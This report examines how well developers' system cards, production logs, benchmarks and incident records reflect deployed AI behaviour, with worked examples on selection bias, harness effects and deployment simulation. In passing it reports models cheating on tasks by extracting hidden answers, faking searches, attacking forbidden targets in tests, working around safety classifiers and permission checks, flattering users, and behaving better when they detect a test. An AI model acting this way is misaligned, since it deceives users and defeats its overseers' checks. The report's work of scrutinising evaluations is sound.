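# How faithfully AI developers' evaluation and incident records represent deployed behaviour

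## What developers record and what a faithful record would show

The companies that build AI systems also compile most of the evidence about how those systems behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, test each new model before release, store records of what happens when people use it, and write up some of its failures. Outsiders rely largely on these materials because few of them can observe a system in use on a large scale. How well the materials represent ordinary behaviour depends on which tests the company runs, which conversations it keeps, what it counts as a failure and what it publishes.

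In this report, the deployed system is the model together with the instructions, filters, tools, settings and routing (the rules that decide which model answers a request) in place when people use it. A developer record is any evaluation result, log or incident report compiled by the company that built the system.

### Three kinds of record

The earliest records are test results. Before a release, the developer runs the model through safety tests and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It publishes many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. Outside testers supplied some of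 the rest, and their findings inform the decision to launch. Developers can also amend a card after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and amended it on three later days that month, once to correct health scores that came from a misconfigured evaluation.

Production logs record people's conversations with a deployed system and, for agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line), the tool calls. Companies keep them mainly to find faults, watch for misuse and improve later models. Outsiders usually see only statistics drawn from them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from inside OpenAI and published only aggregate rates. Their sample excluded enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations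 with file attachments and all use through other companies' software.

An incident report comes last, after a system has caused harm or acted beyond what it was authorised to do. It may be meant to find the cause, warn others or satisfy a law such as the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of AI with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Developers have the documentation and access needed to diagnose an incident, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes, but they have poor incentives to share some of what they find. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses that somebody has to analyse the collected reports before anyone can learn from them.

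Public incident databases exist alongside the companies' own reports, and their contents depend on how they define an incident. The AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection, counts both alleged harms and near harms. The OECD's monitor, which draws on news articles, classifies events that could plausibly have led to harm separately, as "hazards". The same near miss can therefore raise one count but not the other, which is why *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) advises researchers to study how each database works before counting its entries.

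### Existence, rate and comparison claims

Whether a record is faithful depends on the claim being drawn from it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on reasoning from test scores, starts from the same premise, that evidence supports a particular claim and stronger claims need more evidence. A record can be defined as faithful to a claim if a reader who uses it to judge that claim gets the right answer, within a stated margin of error.

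An existence claim is a claim that a behaviour occurs. A rate claim gives its prevalence, the share of conversations, turns or tasks in which it occurs. A comparison claim is a claim that one system shows the behaviour more than another system or its own earlier version.

Suppose company A publishes three accurate reports in a month of its coding agent deleting a user's files without permission. The reports show that the agent does this, but not how often, because readers don't know how many tasks it carried out or how many deletions went unreported. Company B publishes one equally accurate report of the same behaviour in its own agent. If A's agent handled 3 million tasks and B's handled 100,000, the reported rates are 1 per million for A and 10 per million for B, so A looks ten times better despite having more reports. But if B reports every deletion and A reports only one in twenty, A's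 actual rate is 20 per million, twice B's. With counts this small, chance alone could also reverse the order.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long made the same distinction for medical devices. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the guide to its public collection of injury and malfunction reports, the agency warns readers not to use the reports to calculate event rates, track rates over time or compare devices. People under-report events, some reports contain errors, often nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the reports don't include how often people use each device. FDA adds on a companion page, *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, that the number of reports alone cannot establish even that a problem exists. Showing that a problem exists therefore requires at least one event that somebody has checked,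 however many unchecked reports there are.

Even a checked event may be weak evidence about the system as a whole. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that a single bad experience need not imply a system-level problem, but an accumulation of similar reports may. Their main example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that the updated model validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The complaints exposed the behaviour, but measuring the share of conversations it affected would have required usage data.

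The claim that a system never does something is a claim that the rate is zero, which is hard to support. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is a little under 10%.

### The recording chain

Several filters stand between an event in use and a line in a published report. They multiply:

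published events = exposure × true rate × share of use analysed × share detected × share escalated × share disclosed

Exposure is the amount of use in which the event could have happened, counted here in turns (a user's message and the system's reply). A stored turn is "analysed" if the company runs any check on it. The grader, a model or person that labels whether a response shows the behaviour, then detects some of the events. Staff escalate some of the detected cases as possible incidents, and the company discloses some of those. Each share is a fraction of what remained after the previous step. The numbers below are invented.

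| Step | Invented value | Events remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure and true rate | 1,000,000 turns at 40 per 100,000 | 400 |
| Analysed | 60% | 240 |
| Detected by the grader | 75% | 180 |
| Escalated | 10% | 18 |
| Disclosed | one third | 6 |

If six of 400 events are published, the capture rate (the share of real events that end up in the record) is 1.5%. A reader who divides 6 by a million turns gets 0.6 events per 100,000 turns, which is too low by a factor of about 67. Someone who knew all four shares could divide 6 by 0.015 to recover the 400.

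A change in any factor changes the published count, even if behaviour stays the same. If staff escalate 20% of detected cases instead of 10%, the company publishes 12 events instead of 6, and its system appears twice as bad. Doubling the number of turns has the same effect. Conversely, if a new model halves the true rate in the same month that a stricter policy doubles escalation, the count stays at 6 and outsiders see no improvement.

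The example leaves out false alarms, which can outnumber the real cases when a behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one in a thousand turns that don't contain the behaviour would add about 600 false cases to the 180 true ones. The example also assumes that the analysed 60% of use resembles the rest. If the company excludes business customers, for instance, and the behaviour is more common among them, the analysed 60% of turns will contain fewer than 60% of the events.

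Williams and colleagues measured a rate of about this size in production traffic of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They found 35.2 cases per 100,000 of what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This figure counts the cases that a fixed grading procedure flagged, including any false alarms and excluding any cases it missed, so it should not be used as the "true rate" in the formula. The team says the procedure may be imperfect, and its rates apply only to the filtered part of ChatGPT traffic that it could analyse.

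Researchers who have only published records must estimate the earlier factors from outside. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) does this with a model based on the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The model uses proxies for exposure to turn counts into rates, estimates the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search trends to separate surges in public attention from surges in harm. These corrections are sensible for public events, but they cannot show how much of its traffic a company analyses or how many cases its staff escalate. Without those shares, a published count is mostly useful as a lower bound. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* similarly concludes that harms are so widely under-reported that even a public database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable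 lower bound for most kinds of harm.

### Data for monitoring and data for comparison

Companies record much of their data about deployed systems for purposes other than comparison, such as finding faults or meeting reporting rules. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who evaluate deployed AI repeatedly misread such data as if it were designed for comparing systems. Its case study is the reporting that US regulators require for automated vehicles. It is a position paper with no new measurements, and it leaves open how far its remedy applies to other fields, but the four mismatches it describes fit chatbots and agents with little adjustment.

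- Construct: the recorded event is not the thing the claim is about. A count of user complaints, for instance, does not measure how often an assistant is wrong, since users complain only about errors they notice.
- Exposure: the count lacks a denominator, or two counts have different ones. A system with more users has more opportunities to fail.
- Domain: the claim reaches beyond the conditions in which the data arose. A failure rate among programmers says little about the rate among teenagers asking for health advice.
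- Capture: the process that generates the data differs between systems. One company logs every tool call and another samples, or they define the event differently, and part of the apparent gap in behaviour is a gap in record-keeping.

Exposure is the first factor in the recording chain, and capture covers the last four. Domain changes the true rate, which has a single value only for a particular mix of users and tasks. Construct comes before all of these because it determines what counts as an event.

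Lin and colleagues discuss governance together with capture, although their table of remedies gives it a separate row. Governance covers who defines the evidence and who may see it. The organisation with the fullest data usually has an interest in the result. They do not conclude that outsiders should disregard a company's own analyses, because a rigorous comparison may be impossible without the company's exposure data. They ask for an "evaluation contract" that specifies the capability in question, the exposure, the conditions of use, how observations arise and the terms of access. They say an evaluator should begin with the claim and then ask what data would support it, preferably before deployment, because exposure that the company did not log at the time may be impossible to reconstruct.

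A company can have a high raw incident count for reasons other than how its AI behaves. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches AI incidents against the risk disclosures of companies that file with the US securities regulator. OpenAI, which falls outside that group, is linked to more incidents than any company in it except Alphabet. Either ChatGPT's enormous use or press attention could produce that ranking even if OpenAI's technology behaves no worse than other companies'. The paper cautions that incident databases rely on media coverage and over-represent large English-speaking companies.

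Testing every system with an identical procedure does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper about attack success rates, argues that each measurement must capture the intended property in each system, and that an identical procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. In the Astra card, for example, OpenAI reports testing several models on one fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The prompts came from attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so the test favoured the newer model. OpenAI acknowledges that lower refusal rates were to be expected for the earlier models.

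### Tests, internal use and public deployment

Behaviour that looks identical is different evidence depending on whether it occurs in a test, in a company's own use of its system or in public use. Each event described below is therefore labelled with one of these three settings.

In a test, the developer chooses which situations the model faces. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking problems and planted a second, forbidden target in the surrounding test software. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI says these figures describe test conditions with cyber safeguards switched off, and that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. Because the problems were picked for their difficulty, the 55.4% is also not an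 estimate of how often customers saw such attacks.

Developers' staff use models internally for real work, but they are an unusual group of users. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and in very rare cases launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Unlike most incident reports, this one gives a rate with a denominator, but the rate covers only use by Anthropic's staff and behaviour the monitor could detect.

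Deployment simulation has features of both testing and deployment. The developer takes real past conversations and has an unreleased model regenerate the next reply, which no user receives. OpenAI simulated Astra on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and found about 53% fewer flags for the more severe misbehaviour than with GPT-5.6 Sol. It presents the result as a signal about internal risk, because outside customers use the system differently. This report counts simulated events as test events because their rates can differ greatly from those in real use. For calculator hacking by GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 from simulation, but the same grading procedure found 35.2 in public use.

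## How benchmark results are selected and scored

After training a model, a developer chooses which version to test on a benchmark, which tasks to use, what software to run the model in and how many attempts to allow. It also decides how to handle broken tasks and answers that the model got by cheating, and which results to publish. All of these choices can change the score without any dishonesty, and some can change it by more than the gap between competing models.

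### Choosing among variants

Developers often have several candidate versions of a model. Suppose a company has 10 equally good versions, tests each once and publishes the highest score. Each score is the true value plus some noise from the questions drawn or the people who happened to vote, so the highest score probably belongs to a version that got lucky.

If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of the 10 scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true mean. The median excess is slightly lower, at 1.50. This is the value of x at which Φ(x)^10, the chance that all 10 scores land less than x standard deviations above the mean, equals one half. Φ(x) is the same chance for a single score. So if the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the company publishes a score about 15 points too high on average, for a model no better than the other nine.

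| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Excess if the noise is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

In practice, variants differ in quality, so some of the gain from picking the best is real. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 scores is about 22 points above the average, and roughly half of that gain is real improvement. Retesting the winner and discarding its old score removes the part due to luck. If equal amounts of old and new data are pooled instead, half of the luck remains in the score.

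In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators convert these votes, or "battles", into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from pairwise results. The researchers combined data on about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. In a sample of battles scraped from the site in early 2025, they identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta shortly before it launched Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

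The researchers could not see those private scores, so they could not measure what Meta gained. They ran a simulation instead, but the paper reports its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. They also ran an experiment on the leaderboard itself. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they entered two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

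Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation's result depends on a variance the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It calculated that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote. It said the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider may test several variants if there is capacity and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025.

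Arena is right that the 17-point difference is noise, but a provider that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise. The intervals around the two scores are about ±21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. With that much noise, the best of 10 equal variants would score about 16 points too high. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard deviation of only about 5, which would fit a larger number of votes. A 100-point gain from 10 equal variants would require a standard deviation of about 65, far more than either side observed. The effect of choosing the best score is probably real but modest, and largest for a new model with few votes.

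Private testing also gives a company more of the site's prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that increasing the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen on the live site. The experiment still suggests that a model can improve at one kind of test without becoming much more useful elsewhere, and fresh votes from the same site would not reveal that.

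The ranked variant of a model may not be the one people can use. In April 2025 Arena said that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was one that Meta had customised to please human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026), still let providers test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. If a provider later releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release.

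### Broken and leaked tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the project's code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw was a test that required one particular implementation, for instance by checking for a function name that the problem description never mentions. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

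The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones its model found hard. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest score a model could earn honestly would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faults in the test could have caused most of the remaining failures.

Leaked answers raise scores. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, presumably because their training data contained them. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized which version of the software introduced the parameter. A reader can't separate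 these undeserved successes from undeserved failures in an overall score.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. Yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have exceeded 73%, so models must have passed some of them. One reason is that some tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers picked as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Independent audits would be useful because OpenAI's own models compete on both benchmarks.

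Developers can also change the tasks behind a figure after publishing it. In November 2025, Anthropic amended its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, replacing a chart of scores on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, with scores on a set that outsiders cannot freely download. It also corrected the card to say that the model had trained on material from the public test set as well as the public training set. A dated changelog records both changes.

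### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It controls what the model can see, which tools it has and what it remembers between steps. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC puzzles, reports results for the same model in two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal.

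The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
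|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores in their columns and come from different effort levels. This makes little difference here, because the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. Astra scored higher at its lowest effort level with the adapter than at any effort level in the Standard harness.

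OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI says ChatGPT and Codex use both settings.

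If that is so, the adapter score is the better guide to how Astra would handle these puzzles inside OpenAI's products, since settings are part of the deployed system. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it gives all their models the same interface, though that interface can still handicap a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is harder to defend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage did this, setting Astra's 99.9% in one harness against Sol's 7.8% in the other. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

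### Attempts, reruns and revisions

A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. The single-attempt figure suits a user who asks once and has to trust the answer, while the five-attempt figure suits someone who can tell which answer is right, such as a programmer with a reliable test. A score published without the number of attempts could be either one. Repeating the whole benchmark and keeping the best run introduces the same upward bias as choosing among equal variants.

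Developers sometimes revise benchmark results after publishing them. According to TNW, *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five metrics had changed. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. GPT-5.6 Sol's listed score on a hacking benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. Some of the edits favoured Anthropic's models. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run.

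TNW also reports that the draft post journalists received before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live post gave 99.99%. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to reporting the higher-scoring setting.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told *Fortune* that Astra's system card omits the number of items in the internal hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't judge the revisions. On a test with 200 items, 4.2% would be about eight errors and 2% would be four, a difference that chance could easily produce. On a test with 20,000 items, the same percentage difference would be far too large to attribute to chance.

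### Three ways to score cheating

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

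| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 40 fail and 20 involve cheating. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts. Each rule rests on a different assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it would have failed every time, which is probably too harsh. Discarding the attempts assumes that it would have succeeded as often as on its other attempts, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly on tasks they find hard. In METR's case, discarding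 also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, which is why the interval was so wide.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It thinks Sol's abilities in software and research are not far beyond those of other leading models, partly because of other scores OpenAI shared. The cheating is itself a finding about how Sol behaves, and a single time horizon would hide it under any of the three rules. A separate cheating rate would be more informative about that behaviour, although METR warns that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can change this rate too.

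### Rates from adversarial tests

A failure rate on tasks picked for their difficulty, like the hacking problems with forbidden targets, is not an estimate of how often the failure happens in use. The figures OpenAI reported for the launch of Astra also come from difficult or impossible tasks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards and Astra did so 0% of the time. To estimate how often customers would see this behaviour, a reader would also need to know how many of the customers' tasks resemble the test and how many attempts the safeguards stop.

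The same test result can imply very different rates in use, depending on the two unknowns. If one customer task in 1,000 resembles the test and the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, the rate in use is 0.48 × 0.001 × 0.1, or about 5 per 100,000 tasks. If one task in 50 resembles the test and the safeguards stop half the attempts, it is 480 per 100,000. Neither figure includes any failures on ordinary tasks.

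A low failure rate on a test may understate how often a model fails in use. If a model fails in none of 300 runs, its true failure rate on that test could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI designed its test in response to an earlier attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but users will create situations that OpenAI did not anticipate. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

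### Reporting standards and missing results

Researchers have proposed standard formats to make these choices visible. STREAM (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of what the most advanced models can do. Audit Cards (Staufer et al., 2025) are structured accounts of an evaluation's context and methods. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) place both in the same line of documents as model cards and system cards, and ask whether outsiders can connect such documents to the systems people use.

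A thorough account of context and methods would address several of the problems above. It would state the harness and effort level behind Astra's 99.9%, the number of attempts and test items, and how the evaluator treated cheating. METR's post already does much of this for Sol by publishing three estimates and explaining why they differ.

Developers cannot report flaws that nobody has noticed, whatever reporting format they use. When OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems before the team selected 500. An accurate report from that time would have correctly described the benchmark as carefully checked, even though it still contained the faulty tests.

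Selection is also easy to miss, because a report can describe the published variant completely and omit 26 others. A standard could expose it only by requiring developers to disclose every variant and run they tried, including those they abandoned. Readers would still depend on the developer to list them all. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They want independent auditors to have access to confidential records.

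Outside testers may also work under restrictions. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it understood the review as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this in a published note, but if OpenAI had blocked any conclusions, readers might never have learned that they existed.

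Singh and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which Chatbot Arena would permanently publish every score once a provider submits a model and would cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. Arena already comes close to meeting the publication requirement for public models, since it does not stop a test once it has begun and releases the score at the end. Providers can still withdraw an unreleased model before its test is complete.

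## How well tests before release predict behaviour after it

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it would flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger or urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had tested the model in several ways before the release, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what each test showed.

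### What OpenAI saw before the GPT-4o update

The results of the company's offline tests, which run a model on fixed prompts without real users, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. However, no test in its release process tracked sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the process.

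OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. It had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training this update, which it believes probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The trial was therefore a poor check for sycophancy, since a model trained to win users' approval should do well in a trial that measures it.

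Expert testers, the staff who spend time talking to each new model before its release, came closest to noticing the sycophancy. Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a vague worry from a few people against good results from all the other tests. It released the update and later said that this was the wrong decision.

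OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that scale, two days of monitoring were enough to reveal the sycophancy. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

### Why test results and behaviour in use come apart

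Tests before release do not fully predict behaviour after it, mainly because they cover too little, developers deliberately choose difficult prompts, and models can often detect that they are being tested.

OpenAI's tests before release covered too narrow a range of behaviour, which explains much of what went wrong with GPT-4o. A developer usually has to think of a failure before writing a test for it. In early 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly concerned malicious users trying to cause harm. The company also checked answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. Neither category includes an ordinary user who wants encouragement for a bad plan.

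Testing a model on difficult prompts distorts estimates of how often it will answer badly in ordinary use. OpenAI's system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", which come from real conversations in which earlier models answered badly. Williams and colleagues list GPT-5.4's results on these prompts alongside the rates their graders later found in ordinary ChatGPT use.

| Category | Unsafe replies to difficult prompts | Flagged replies in use, per 100,000 | Test rate divided by rate in use |
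|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

The ratio in the last column varies too much for a reader to use a single figure to convert test results into rates in use. Even the order of the categories changes. GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on the violence prompts as on the sexual ones, but in use, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violent content. Non-violent wrongdoing still occurred in use despite a perfect test score.

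A new model can also do worse than its predecessor in tests without a visible decline in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe, compared with 3.3% from the model it replaced. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses when it tried the new version on real users. The simulated conversations may be of a kind that is rare in real use, or the trial may have included too few of them to show a difference. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

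The remaining reason is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises or reasons about being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves after release, and adding more tests of the same kind will not correct this.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues try to reduce all three problems by starting from real conversations. Their method has six steps, in which X is the unreleased model, Y is the model already in use, and c is a category of misbehaviour.

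1. Sample. The team draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which makes a prefix, and discards the rest.
2. Regenerate. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. Look for new behaviours. An automated audit searches the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the team does not yet track.
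4. Freeze the graders. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions that a grader model will use to label each one.
5. Forecast. The graders label the simulated replies. The share they flag for category c is r_c(X → Y), and the team takes this as its forecast of r_c(X), the share that they will flag once X is in use.
6. Remeasure. After the release, the same graders label real replies from X, which gives r_c(X) itself.

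The model that writes the reply comes before the arrow, and the model whose conversations supplied the prefix comes after it. The forecast for GPT-5.4, for instance, is r_c(5.4 → 5.2), because GPT-5.2 was its predecessor in the study.

Because the prompts are a random sample of use, nobody has to guess which situations matter or convert the rates. The team describes the remaining problems as sample size and auditing. The sample must be large enough to contain the failure, and the audit or the graders must detect it. In the GPT-4o case, a simulation would have produced many sycophantic replies, but it would have helped only if somebody had looked for sycophancy or the audit had detected it unprompted.

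X also writes only one reply per conversation, and everything before that reply comes from Y. Because a different model has shaped the earlier conversation, the simulation may miss effects that build over several turns, such as a sycophantic model drawing a user further into a delusion. In preliminary experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

### The forecasts for the GPT-5 series

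The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts and some other traffic. About 700,000 of the conversations were with GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe answers about self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading.

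Three of the four models had a predecessor in the data, so there were 60 forecasts to check. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests before looking at the outcome.

For nine of the content categories, both simulation and the difficult-prompt tests predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases, this gives 27 comparisons. The behaviour's rate in deployment changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13, and the difficult-prompt tests did so in 7.

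Simulation clearly did better than the difficult prompts, but the sample is small. In five of the 13 cases, only simulation was right. If the two methods were equally good, simulation would be the right one all five times with a probability of one in 32. But three of the five cases concern extremism, where none of the models had failed any difficult prompt, so that test could not detect a change in either direction. A developer also does not know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

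Simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across the 60 forecasts, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the behaviour is common or rare. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

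The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that gets this ordering roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the forecasts and the observed rates, calculated from the rates in the paper, is about 0.88. Using the old GPT-5.2 rates as the forecasts instead gives 0.87.

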